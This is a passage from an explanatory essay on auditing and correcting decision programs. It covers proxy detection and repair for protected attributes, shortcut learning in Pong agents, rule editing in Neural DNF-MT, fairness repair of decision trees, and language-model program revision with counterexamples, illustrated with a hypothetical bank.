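P( p(x, u) ≠ p(x, u′) )

where p is the rest of the program, x is an applicant, u is the part's result for that applicant and u′ is its result for another applicant, chosen at random. It is the probability that swapping the result changes the decision. The auditor sets a minimum association ε and a minimum influence δ, and a part that reaches both counts as a proxy use.

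The postcode flag has an association of 0.16 with group membership, which is above the limit of 0.1 that Datta and colleagues use in one of their main experiments. Guessing an applicant's group from the flag would be right about 80% of the time. The flag's influence in the original program is 0.25, because swapping it never changes the decision for members of group A, whom the program refuses anyway. When the employee deletes the group term, the influence of the flag, which is a proxy for that protected attribute, doubles to 0.5.

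A part of the program counts as a proxy only if it predicts the protected attribute and the attribute also predicts it. A rule against using anything that predicts the attribute would forbid most programs, because enough information about people, taken together, can usually predict any protected attribute. If only the last digit of a postcode predicts race, a part that uses just that digit is a proxy, but the whole postcode is not, because race does not predict the rest of it. The method therefore looks for parts of the program that nearly reconstruct the attribute, rather than removing all of the attribute's influence.

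### Why the program's text matters

A proxy can affect decisions without causing any difference between groups. Datta and colleagues imagine a retailer that uses purchases such as prenatal vitamins to identify pregnant customers and sends them adverts for baby products. To hide this, it also sends the adverts to customers who are not pregnant and ignore adverts. Suppose half of each group ignores adverts, and the retailer leaves out the pregnant customers who do. Half of each group then receives the adverts, but only pregnant customers read them.

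A comparison of the two groups would find no difference. But someone with the program's text could find the test for prenatal vitamins, measure how closely its result matches pregnancy, and see that swapping the result changes who gets an advert. A bank could similarly balance its figures by approving members of group A who had already borrowed elsewhere.

Datta and colleagues also prove that no definition based only on a program's inputs and outputs can meet four reasonable requirements:

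- A program uses the protected attribute if it reads the attribute and the attribute can change the output.
- The verdict stays the same if the program calculates one of its inputs from the others instead of reading it.
- Adding an input that never affects the output makes no difference.
- A program does not use the attribute if all its inputs are unrelated to it.

Their proof uses three yes/no quantities. Suppose half the applicants are in group A and half were born on an even date, and the two facts are unrelated. The third quantity, M, is "yes" for anyone who is in group A or was born on an even date, but not both. A program approves anyone who has a "yes" for M or is in group A, but not both. The program uses group membership, because changing it alone changes the decision.

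The program could also calculate M from the birth date and the group, even though the group should not affect the verdict. The group then cancels out, so the program approves exactly the people born on even dates. Another program could make the same decisions from the birth date alone, which is unrelated to the group, so it clearly doesn't use group membership. A definition based on behaviour alone would have to classify both programs the same way.

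Datta and colleagues therefore judge the program's text. A program that works out M and then compares it with the group counts as using group membership, and a program that checks the birth date does not. This is a good argument for having access to the text, but it also means that an engineer could change the verdict by rewriting the program without changing any of its decisions. Datta and colleagues assume that the company is honest and isn't trying to evade the test.

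The same definition applies in principle to a neural network, since its formulas are also text. But a deep network written in the researchers' language, which has only arithmetic, logic, comparisons and if-then branching, would be an impossibly large program. Their software works on decision trees, collections of trees, rule lists and linear models.

### Detection, judgement and repair

The software needs a sample of people whose protected attribute the auditor knows. It then works as follows:

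1. It measures the association and influence of every part of the program, and lists the parts that reach both limits.
2. People decide whether each use is acceptable.
3. For an unacceptable use, the software tries replacing the part, or something inside or next to it, with a constant. It keeps the replacement that does the least harm to accuracy, provided that the association or the influence falls below its limit.
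4. It checks the new program and repeats the process until no unacceptable use remains.

This process always ends, because every repair makes the program smaller and replacing the whole part with a constant always works. In a decision tree, the best constant is usually the most common outcome among the past cases that reach that point.

Datta and colleagues tried the method on four datasets. In each case, the program did not receive the protected attribute.

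| Prediction | Protected attribute | Part that stood in for it | Researchers' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Marital status | Age, sex and investment losses combined | Remove |
| Use of contraception | Religion | Low level of education | Possibly a concern |
| Poor school grades | Alcohol use | Little time spent studying | Acceptable |
| Having a student loan | Health | Number of children | Possibly inappropriate |
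| Having a credit card | Health | Low income | Acceptable |

Step 2 needs human judgement because the numbers for association and influence could be the same for two factors that raise different levels of concern. Study time reveals something about a student's drinking, but it is also plainly relevant to their grades. The researchers would have been more concerned if the program had used the father's education as a sign of drinking.

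For the income program, researchers trained a decision tree on census records of about 48,000 people and left out marital status. The tree used relationship status, which was a more detailed version of the same thing. They removed that too and trained a new tree. Its predictions had little association with marital status overall, but one part of it tested whether someone was 31 or younger, of a particular sex, and had investment losses of no more than $1,882.50. This combination had an association and influence of about 0.1 each.

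When age, sex and investment losses were deleted from the records, the software replaced a small part of the tree with a constant and left most of the rest unchanged, even though losing those entries could have made the predictions much worse. This suggests that a bank employee who deletes an entry and reruns the search should check the new program for proxies as carefully as the old one. They should also check each entry in the new proxy separately, since a bank would probably object to the use of sex whether or not it revealed marital status.

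The researchers tested how much repair changes a program's decisions, using records of about 700 Portuguese school students. They trained one tree to predict grades and another to predict alcohol use, and inserted the second into the first at random places. The software found the inserted tree every time. The number of students whose decisions changed after repair grew in proportion to the inserted tree's influence. Some repairs changed no decisions because they removed branches that served no purpose.

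Agreement with the old program is only a rough guide to accuracy. The old program contained a tree that should not have been used to predict grades, so some of the changed decisions may be better. A bank would need to compare the repaired program's decisions with actual repayments and check how the repair affected each group's approval rate.

The method can also miss a proxy that is spread over the program. For example, twenty parts might each have too little influence to reach the limit but have a strong effect together. Datta and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that checking every combination of parts could take far too long.

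In a hybrid system, the method would treat the network's score as one part of the program. If the bank used only the score from the postcode example, the test for a low score would have an association of 0.12 with group membership and an influence of 0.46. The software could warn the bank about the score, but it could repair the program only by replacing the test, or one of the outcomes it leads to, with a constant.

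### The opponent's paddle

The most direct test of removal in a system with named concepts used the game Pong. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents called SCoBots, which choose their actions in stages. The first stage lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position and colour. The next calculates relations between them, such as distance and speed. A small neural network then learns to choose actions based on these named quantities, and the VIPER algorithm distils the network into a decision tree.

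When the researchers read the tree for Pong, they saw that it compared the height of the agent's paddle with the height of the opponent's paddle and made little use of the ball's position. This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle up and down with the ball, after a short delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle were 99.6% correlated. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may have been the more reliable guide.

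Ordinary networks had also learned to locate the ball from the opponent's paddle, but the usual way of examining them did not reveal this. Researchers usually use importance maps, which highlight the areas of the screen that affect a network's choice. The maps for Pong highlighted the ball and both paddles, which is where a sensible player would look, but they did not show what the network used the opponent's paddle for. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that one Pong agent's maps highlighted the scoreboard and the opponent's paddle, neither of which a player needs. The researchers used maps like these to decide which areas to hide from new agents.

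Delfosse and colleagues confirmed what they had read in the tree by making the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both the SCoBots and the ordinary networks dropped to the level of random play. The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents, which played well whether or not the opponent was visible. In ordinary Pong, the new agents averaged 17.5, compared with 17.2 for the agents that had used the opponent's paddle and 16.4 for networks that worked from the pixels.

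This is a success for readable programs. The researchers found a factor they had not known about and removed it by training new agents without it, rather than by deleting a line from the finished tree. The new agents did just as well in ordinary play. Deleting the line would have had much the same effect as hiding the opponent, which left the tree without a useful value for the opponent's position, so the agents stopped returning the ball. Retraining worked because the new agents could learn to follow the ball instead. A bank that removes a proxy and searches again will get a similar result only if its records contain a better measure of what the proxy stood for.

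The removal also eliminated more than the fault, since a good player might watch the opponent to decide where to aim, and the new agents could no longer do that. They managed without it because steep shots are hard for this opponent to return.

Other features of the experiment make the result less general:

- The agents received nearly perfect descriptions of the objects, taken from the game's memory rather than from the picture. In a separate test, the researchers hid 5% of the objects and made positions inaccurate by a few pixels. This noticeably harmed only one of the nine games, but they tested agents that still chose actions with a network rather than a tree.
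- The researchers trained each kind of agent only three times per game.
- They removed other concepts from the Pong agents too, including colours and straight-line distances, so the two sets of agents differed in more than their access to the opponent. The tree and the invisible opponent still make it very likely that the opponent's paddle was the cause.
- Removing concepts before training changes everything the agent learns afterwards. In Boxing, agents with fewer concepts scored 69.0, compared with 97.1 for agents with all of them.

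Removing a concept could not fix the agents' behavior in the game Kangaroo, because no concept was misleading them. A mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captured joey, but the agents stayed near the bottom and punched monkeys, which earned more points. The researchers had to add a reward for getting closer to the joey, and the agents then completed the level.

### Later tests of the Pong result

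In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, including several members of the same team, tested how far naming the objects protects agents from such shortcuts. They changed 17 Atari games in ways that mostly made them easier or left the difficulty the same. When the opponent's paddle in Pong stopped moving while the ball travelled towards the agent, a standard network's score fell from 18 to −15. In Kangaroo, another network's score fell from 14,269 to 15 when the researchers removed the usual dangers. People who had practised for 10 to 15 minutes did better on the changed version in 13 of 15 games.

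The SCoBots' performance dropped by about 20% overall, the least of any agent. New colours hardly affected them or the other agents that work with objects, but most changes to how the games worked still caused large drops. Naming the objects removed some irrelevant factors, such as colour, but not others.

Blüml and colleagues argue that engineers can expose a network's shortcuts only by changing its environment. If so, a readable program has an advantage even when it can't be trusted on its own, because engineers can read it to decide which changes to try. Delfosse and colleagues, for example, thought of hiding the opponent after reading the tree.

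In a second study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) question whether agents need named objects. They gave networks a picture of the game with everything except the objects blanked out. The table compares these networks' scores in Pong with those of networks that received the full picture or a list of named objects and their positions.

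| Input | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stops moving | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full picture | 21 | −4.4 | not reported |
| Picture showing only the objects | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| List of named objects | 21 | −21 | −20.9 |

The agents with the list did worst, although it contained the ball's exact position. Blüml and colleagues suggest that a network working from a picture more easily uses objects that are close together, as the ball and the agent's paddle are when the ball bounces. In a list, the opponent's height is as easy to use as the ball's. Simpler pictures, in which the objects were plain rectangles, gave scores of 8 to 12 when the opponent stopped moving. The benefit did not extend to every game. Still, the agents given these pictures avoided the shortcut without anyone having to find and remove it. An engineer could learn this only by testing the agents on altered games, because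 their networks are no more readable than others.

The search for a program can make the same mistake as the agents. In *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) used a search for short formulas to work out the rules of Pong from the game's memory. The search found the ball's speed correctly, but it also used the ball's speed as the speed of the opponent's paddle. In fact, the paddle moves down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above it. That rule is more complicated, so the search selected the simpler formula, which was nearly always right. A penalty for length, which makes programs easier to read, can therefore favour a proxy over the real cause.

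Dillies and colleagues point out that turning a picture into named objects does not break the link between the ball and the paddle. They proposed changing the ball's speed in the game's memory to see whether the rule for the paddle changes with it, but had not yet built this test into their search. A bank has less freedom to experiment, since it can't move an applicant to another district to find out whether they would still repay.

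### When removal harms the group

Removing a protected attribute can also hurt the people it describes. One rule in Rudin's list for predicting arrests predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20. If a court deleted only the test for sex, the list would predict arrest for women of that age too. If the police rarely arrest young women, the edited list would greatly overstate their risk.

The same can happen with loans. Suppose a bank's applicants include 150 women and 25 men who have been out of work for more than a year. Most of the women took parental leave, and 12 of the 150 (8%) fail to repay. Most of the men had lost their jobs, and 10 of the 25 (40%) fail to repay. The bank refuses any group of applicants in which more than 10% fail to repay. A program that reads the applicant's sex can approve the women and refuse the men. A program that does not read it has to treat all 175 alike, and since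 22 of them (12.6%) fail to repay, it refuses everyone, including 138 women who would have repaid.

The best reply is that sex is itself a proxy here for why the applicant stopped working, which the bank could ask. With separate entries for parental leave and unemployment, the program could approve the women without reading their sex, and it would also approve fathers who had taken leave. This takes the bank some effort, and it helps only if somebody notices that an entry is missing.

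Another reply is that a search that can use a person's sex will do so wherever it improves the score. It might approve women with career gaps but also take points from women elsewhere, especially if the records reflect past prejudice. People would then have to judge each use separately, as they do with proxies in Datta and colleagues' method. Even the helpful rule treats two people with the same history differently because of their sex, which many people would consider unfair and the law may forbid.

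The bank can keep the attribute out of the program without deleting it from all its records. Auditors need to know each applicant's group to measure an association, and they may have to infer it if the bank has never collected it. Datta and colleagues accept that it may seem odd to infer a protected attribute to stop a program from doing so. They argue that the purpose matters, and compare the practice to affirmative action, which also depends on knowing who belongs to a minority. If the bank deleted the attribute everywhere, the postcode program would still refuse 80% of group A and 20% of group B, but nobody at the bank could tell.

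## Correcting a program and keeping it corrected

A bank employee who disagrees with a refusal can correct that one decision or the rule behind it. Suppose the network gives an applicant's written statement a stability score of 0.65, and the employee reads the statement and changes the score to 0.8. The program now approves the applicant, but the network will make the same mistake with the next similar statement. Changing the rule affects everyone it applies to, which may include people the employee wasn't thinking of. Premise 5 is that an edit to a rule changes what the editor meant to change, and that the change lasts.

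### Correcting one case

Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested corrections to individual cases on knee X-rays. One network estimated ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and a small second network used these estimates to grade arthritis from 0 to 3. The researchers then replaced some estimates with radiologists' readings. Correcting two concepts reduced the root mean square error from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3.

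Entering the true concept values slightly increased the error in a version whose training gave little weight to accurate concepts. The second network had probably come to rely on leakage, which the correction removed. A version that learned to grade from the true concepts improved the most when the researchers corrected all ten concepts, but it did slightly worse than the others without corrections.

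Correcting one concept may also leave related ones wrong. *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) points out that earlier designs treat concepts separately, and proposes a design that passes a correction on to correlated concepts. Without this, an employee who changes "has a job" to "yes" might still have to correct "has a regular income".

This kind of correction has made recent systems more accurate. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in which researchers raised the score of every concept labelled as present. Accuracy rose from 81.74% to 87.06%. For every 10,000 photographs, about 750 wrong answers became right and 218 right answers became wrong. The system in *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) classifies a picture from a written description of it. Adding one phrase typical of the correct class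 raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points on the classes it most often got wrong. But the researchers used the correct answer to choose the phrase, so a person who doesn't know the answer might get a much smaller gain.

### How far an edit reaches

An edit to a rule can affect many more cases than the editor has in mind, especially if the computer tries the rules in order. Suppose the bank uses this list, in which `history` is the number of years covered by an applicant's credit records:

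```
if   applicant.history < 2:                      refuse
elif applicant.debt > 0.4 * applicant.income:    refuse
elif applicant.missed_payments == 0:             approve
else:                                            refuse
```

The first rule catches 300 of 1,000 applicants. An employee thinks it is unfair to 40 recent immigrants who have good credit records abroad, and deletes it. All 300 now go to the later rules. If those rules reject 60 for large debts and 15 others for a missed payment, the program approves the remaining 225.

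The search had kept the rule about missed payments because it worked for people with at least two years of records. Someone with a three-month history has had few chances to miss a payment, so a clean record is much weaker evidence about them. The employee did not change that rule, but deleting the first one meant that the program now relied on the missed-payments rule for people with short histories, and nobody had tested it on them.

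A narrower edit would keep the first rule and put an exception above it for applicants with good foreign records and modest debts. It would change at most 40 decisions. Before adopting any edit, the bank can run the old and new programs on the same past applicants and list every decision that differs. From that list, the employee would have seen the 225 approvals, but not how many of those applicants would repay.

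The order of the rules matters less if the program approves anyone who meets at least one of them. Deleting a rule then affects only the applicants who meet that rule and no other.

### Turning a network into rules and back

Logicians call this form, in which several "and" rules are joined by "or", disjunctive normal form (DNF). Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, built a network with the same structure, so that people could take out its rules, edit them and put them back. It has a layer of "and" nodes followed by a layer of "or" nodes. Each node computes

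ŷ = tanh(Σ wᵢxᵢ + β), with β = δ(max|wᵢ| − Σ|wᵢ|)

The inputs xᵢ run from −1 (false) to 1 (true), the wᵢ are weights, and tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1. A node counts as true if its result is positive. Setting δ to 1 makes the node an "and", and setting it to −1 makes it an "or".

If a node has three weights of 6 and δ is 1, β is 6 − 18 = −12. When all three inputs are true, the sum is 18 − 12 = 6, and tanh turns this into almost exactly 1. When one input is false, the sum is 6 + 6 − 6 − 12 = −6, which gives almost exactly −1. The table shows the sum before tanh for every case.

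| True inputs | "And" node | "Or" node |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 30 |
| 2 | −6 | 18 |
| 1 | −18 | 6 |
| 0 | −30 | −6 |

The "and" node is positive only if all three inputs are true, and the "or" node is negative only if all three are false. A weight of −6 reverses an input, so the node requires it to be false, and a weight of 0 makes the node ignore it.

During training, the weights can take any value. The researchers start with δ close to zero and gradually raise its size to 1, because a network that must behave logically from the start may fail to learn any rules. The network learns from rewards by PPO, like an ordinary network. Its last layer turns the results into probabilities for each action. Penalties draw the weights of the "or" nodes towards −6, 0 or 6 and push the nodes towards clear answers. If the best policy always takes the same action in the same situation, another penalty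 pushes the network towards marking exactly one action as true.

After training, software converts the network into rules:

1. It removes every connection that the network can lose without a noticeable change in behaviour.
2. It sets weights below a chosen limit to 0 and rounds the rest to −6 or 6, depending on their sign.
3. It removes any connections that are no longer needed.
4. It writes each remaining node as a logical rule. Weights of 6, 6 and −6 become "a and b and not c".

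Some tasks require a policy that chooses partly at random. For these, the software rounds only the "and" nodes, and the rules give a probability for each action.

The conversion also works in reverse for policies that don't involve chance. An engineer can edit the rules, and the software turns each condition back into a weight of 6 or −6. Baugh and colleagues prove that the rounded network and the rules agree on every combination of true and false inputs. The bank could therefore run the edited network and still have rules that describe exactly how it decides from those inputs. The proof does not cover the rounding itself, which can change what the network does.

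The researchers tried the method on short corridors in which some cells swap left and right, on the card game blackjack, on a taxi that must pick up and deliver a passenger, and on a corridor with three doors. The table gives average rewards. In the corridors, every step subtracts one point from the reward.

| Task | Ordinary network | Neural DNF-MT | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short corridor, agent knows its cell | −3.00 | −3.00 | −3.00 |
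| Short corridor, agent sees only walls | −9.34 | −9.34 | −9.61 |
| Blackjack | −0.057 | −0.068 | −0.099 |
| Taxi | 7.55 | 7.42 | 7.60 |
| Corridor with doors | −8.00 | −8.00 | −8.00 |

When the agent knows its cell, the whole policy is "go left in cell 1 and right everywhere else". The blackjack program is far less readable, with 37 ordinary rules and 201 lines of probabilities in the published example. It also played worse than the network it came from. In the taxi task, the researchers could not get the new network to learn from rewards, so they distilled it from an ordinary one. The taxi rules score well in the table, but in two of ten evaluations they sometimes failed to finish within 200 steps. The network scored 7.93 when it always took its most likely action.

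Rounding caused much of the loss, because it gives weak conditions the same weight as decisive ones. In one network for the corridor with doors, three conditions supported an action, with weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. The network did not select the action when only the 0.76 condition held. Rounding set all three weights to 6, so that condition alone was enough to select the action, and the rules selected two actions at once. In *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (2025), Baugh, Perreault and colleagues reduce such losses in classification tasks by splitting nodes that contain several nested rules into smaller nodes before the conversion.

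### The corridor with a different ending

The editing experiment used the corridor with doors. The agent sees a 3 × 3 area in front of it and has to turn right, then open and pass through three doors to reach a goal. Of 32 training runs, 26 produced a network that could do this, and 25 of those networks yielded working rules.

The researchers then changed how the task ends. In one version, the agent has to stop in front of the goal and use its door-opening action on it. In the other, it has to step onto the goal first. They edited one set of rules for each version. The rules for stopping in front of the goal were:

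```
turn right:   a5 and a8
go forward:   a2 and not a1
open:         a3
open:         a1 and a12 and not a3
```

Both edited programs finished in the fewest possible steps. So did the networks that the researchers rebuilt from them, without any further training.

The labels a1 to a12 stand for concepts that another network learned to extract from the agent's view. To edit these rules sensibly, a person has to know what the concepts detect, so the researchers used software to find a short definition of each one in terms of the cells in view. This is manageable when the input is nine cells, but it would be much harder if the input were a written statement.

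The test was also very small. The corridor never changes and the best route takes eight or nine steps, so a harmful side effect in another situation would not have shown up. The researchers wrote the edits themselves and knew exactly what the new task required. The experiment is good evidence that an edit can pass from rules into a network intact, but it gives little reason to think people will foresee everything an edit does.

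Without further training, an ordinary network trained on the original corridor failed both new versions. But the researchers did not try to edit its weights, so the experiment does not show that editing rules works better than editing a network directly. The 2026 ImageNet study suggests that editing a network directly can work if its designers have built in named concepts. In one case, the researchers corrected a classification by setting the score for "a sign that says barbershop" to zero. But raising the scores of concepts that were present made 2.67% of the correct answers wrong. An ordinary network has no named score to change. Koh and colleagues explain that even if engineers find a pattern of activity that predicts a concept, it is unclear how to change that concept alone.

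### Correcting a program to meet a requirement

The bank may know what result it wants without knowing which lines to change. *Fairness-guided SMT-based Rectification of Decision Trees and Random Forests* (Zhang, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2020) presents FairRepair, which edits a decision tree until its approval rates for different groups are close enough. For men and women, each group's rate must be at least a set fraction of the other's, such as 0.8.

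The tool first splits every path through the tree by sex and counts how many past applicants follow each part. It then calculates the smallest change in the two approval rates that would meet the requirement. Next, a solver, software that looks for values satisfying a set of formulas, chooses which paths should switch between "approve" and "refuse". If no choice works, the tool divides some paths further. Zhang and colleagues prove that the tool always finds a repair, and that the number of changed decisions is at most α times the minimum, where the user can choose any α above 1.

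The smallest change may not be the one the bank wants. Suppose the tree approves 50% of men and 20% of women, and c is 0.8. With 500 applicants of each sex, the smallest repair approves 100 more women, which raises their rate to 40%. With 200 men and 800 women, raising the women's rate to 40% would change 160 decisions, but refusing 50 more men would also meet the requirement by lowering the men's rate to 25%. The tool would target the second repair, which approves no additional women.

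On census records of 48,842 people, the researchers repaired decision trees that predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The original trees predicted a high income for 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women. After repair with c set to 0.95, the figures were 30.9% and 29.3%, and accuracy had fallen from 96.3% to 90.5%. When the researchers repaired for race instead of sex, accuracy fell only to 94.8%. They used the same records for training and repair, so the results might be worse for new people. The fall in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because accuracy means agreement with the records. For example, if a bank's records contain prejudiced decisions, a fair program's decisions should differ from some of them.

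The repaired tree can fail the test that changes only a person's sex, so a bank might not be allowed to use it. Zhang and colleagues defend separate rules for each group because groups can differ in other attributes. If most men had one level of education and most women another, a program that looked only at education would have to approve both levels or refuse both to give men and women similar approval rates. Proxy repair takes the opposite approach and does not guarantee equal approval rates.

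FairRepair took less than five minutes to repair a tree with about 5,000 paths, and up to half an hour to repair a random forest, in which 30 trees vote on each decision. In the single-tree experiments, it never had to divide a path, so the repaired trees were no larger than before. But a person would struggle to read 5,000 paths and would have to rely on the tool's guarantee.

### Showing a language model what went wrong

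A language model can also revise its program to meet a requirement, but a score alone gives it little information about what to change. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) give the model a counterexample, a specific case in which the program breaks the requirement.

Their programs solve planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks or pushing boxes in the game Sokoban. The language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes a Python function that estimates how far a situation is from the goal. A simple procedure called hill climbing then keeps making moves that lower the estimate, and gets stuck if no move does. To prevent this, every unsolved situation the procedure could reach must have a move that lowers the estimate.

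Software checks each function on a set of training puzzles and stops at the first failure. It then sends the model the situation where the function failed, the function's estimate for that situation, and its estimates for every possible next situation. In one puzzle, two blocks each stood where the other had to go. The function gave this situation an estimate of 4 but gave 5 to the result of picking up either block, because it accounted for the blocks being in each other's way only once the arm was holding one. The revised function accounts for this from the start. It gives the first situation a 6, so picking up a block now lowers the estimate and counts as progress.

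The researchers compared this with an earlier method in which the model writes 25 functions and the software keeps the one with the best score. They tested each method on 900 new puzzles, most of them much larger than the training puzzles.

| Method | Solved by hill climbing | Solved by a search that can backtrack |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 25 functions | 430 | 573 |
| Revision after a score | 412.3 | 572.7 |
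| Revision after a counterexample | 623.3 | not reported |

Counterexamples also saved a lot of work. The model wrote an average of 3.4 functions per run instead of 25, and checking them took about 11 minutes for each type of puzzle, compared with 206 hours of computing time. But the new method did worse on the block puzzles with hill climbing, solving 77.3 of the 90, while the best of 25 functions solved them all.

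In 2,700 attempts at the new puzzles, a function broke the requirement only once. The other failures were due to the time limit. This is encouraging because the software had checked the requirement only on small puzzles, for at most 30 seconds each. Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that such checks do not prove that a function will always work, and that unrestricted Python is harder to interpret than a more limited language.

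A bank could use the same method for any requirement that software can check. For example, it might require that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal. A counterexample would be two applicants who differ only in income, where the program approves the one who earns less and refuses the one who earns more.

### Correcting a program with examples

A user who cannot read or edit code may still know the right answer for a particular case. A search can use such answers to find the program the user wants, as long as it allows for mistakes by the neural network. Barnaby, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, give the example of someone who wants to count the entries above 5 in a handwritten list of 3, 0, 6 and 7. The right answer is 2, but if the network reads the 0 as an 8, the correct program returns 3, and an ordinary search rejects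 it because its output differs from the user's answer.

Their tool, SmartLabel, lets the network give several possible readings. It uses conformal prediction, which tests the network on labelled examples to determine how many readings to include so that the true one is among them with a chosen high probability. Here the second entry might be 0 or 8, so the correct program could return 2 or 3, and SmartLabel keeps the program because 2 is possible.

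This also leaves many wrong programs as candidates. To eliminate them, SmartLabel asks the user either for the right answer to a new case or for the true reading of one input. It chooses the question whose least helpful answer would rule out the most programs. It stops when all the remaining programs give the same results.

The researchers tested SmartLabel on 112 tasks that involved editing photographs, searching for them, or doing arithmetic with pictures of digits. It found the intended program in 98.4% of runs, compared with 65.0% and 58.0% for two older tools that assumed the network's output was correct. On average, it started with about 1,500 possible programs and needed 4.9 rounds of questions, versus 93.9 when the questions were chosen at random. It failed in nine of 560 runs, seven times because the correct reading was missing from the network's list and twice because it reached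 the time limit.

Software simulated the user and always answered correctly. A real user who gave one wrong answer could eliminate the intended program, since SmartLabel accounts for errors by the network but not by the user. The method also assumes that the language contains the program the user wants. If two bank employees disagreed about who deserves a loan, there might be no program that fits all their answers.

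### Whether corrections last

Editing a program doesn't change the process that produced it. Suppose the bank's search gives each program a penalty of one point for each rule and one point for each percent of past applicants the program gets wrong. If the rule about short credit histories lowers the error by three percentage points, deleting it raises the penalty by two points. The search will therefore probably put the rule back the next time the bank runs it on the same records. The bank is likely to run it again, because banks need to update their programs as the economy changes.

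Further training could also undo an edit to a network. Baugh and colleagues suggest using an edited program as the starting point for training on a new task, but leave this to future work. Training might barely change the edited rules, because tanh is almost flat at 6 and −6, so small changes to a weight there hardly affect the result and the weight gets only small updates. However, some training methods enlarge small updates, and training would still favor changing a rule that lowers the agent's reward.

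A correction has a better chance of lasting if the bank stores it outside the program, where the next search has to take it into account. There are several ways to do this:

- **Remove the factor from the records or the language.** The search can then never name it again, as with the opponent's paddle in Pong, but it may find a proxy.
- **Keep the requirement as a test.** In the experiments by Pereira and colleagues, every revised function had to pass all the training puzzles, so a revision could not bring back an old failure on those puzzles without the software noticing, unless the check ran out of time. A language model that receives only a score has no such protection, and the Atari controllers often became worse from one version to the next.
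- **Keep the corrected cases.** SmartLabel rejects any program that could not have produced the user's answers. A search that minimises average error would treat the same answers as ordinary data, and ten corrected cases among 10,000 records would hardly affect it.
- **Repeat the repair.** The bank could run a tool such as FairRepair after every update. The new tree would meet the requirement again, but it might change the decisions for different people.

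None of these experiments measured how long a correction lasts. Koh and colleagues corrected one case at a time, and the studies of neural DNF-MT and FairRepair ended with the corrected program. Pereira and colleagues came closest, because their functions kept the required property on new puzzles. But nobody then continued the search with different training puzzles or a different goal.

A bank could delete a rule, run the search again on 20 random samples of its records, and count how often the rule comes back. It should also compare the decisions made before and after the deletion, because a new rule about the applicant's age could reject most of the same people as the old rule about short credit histories.
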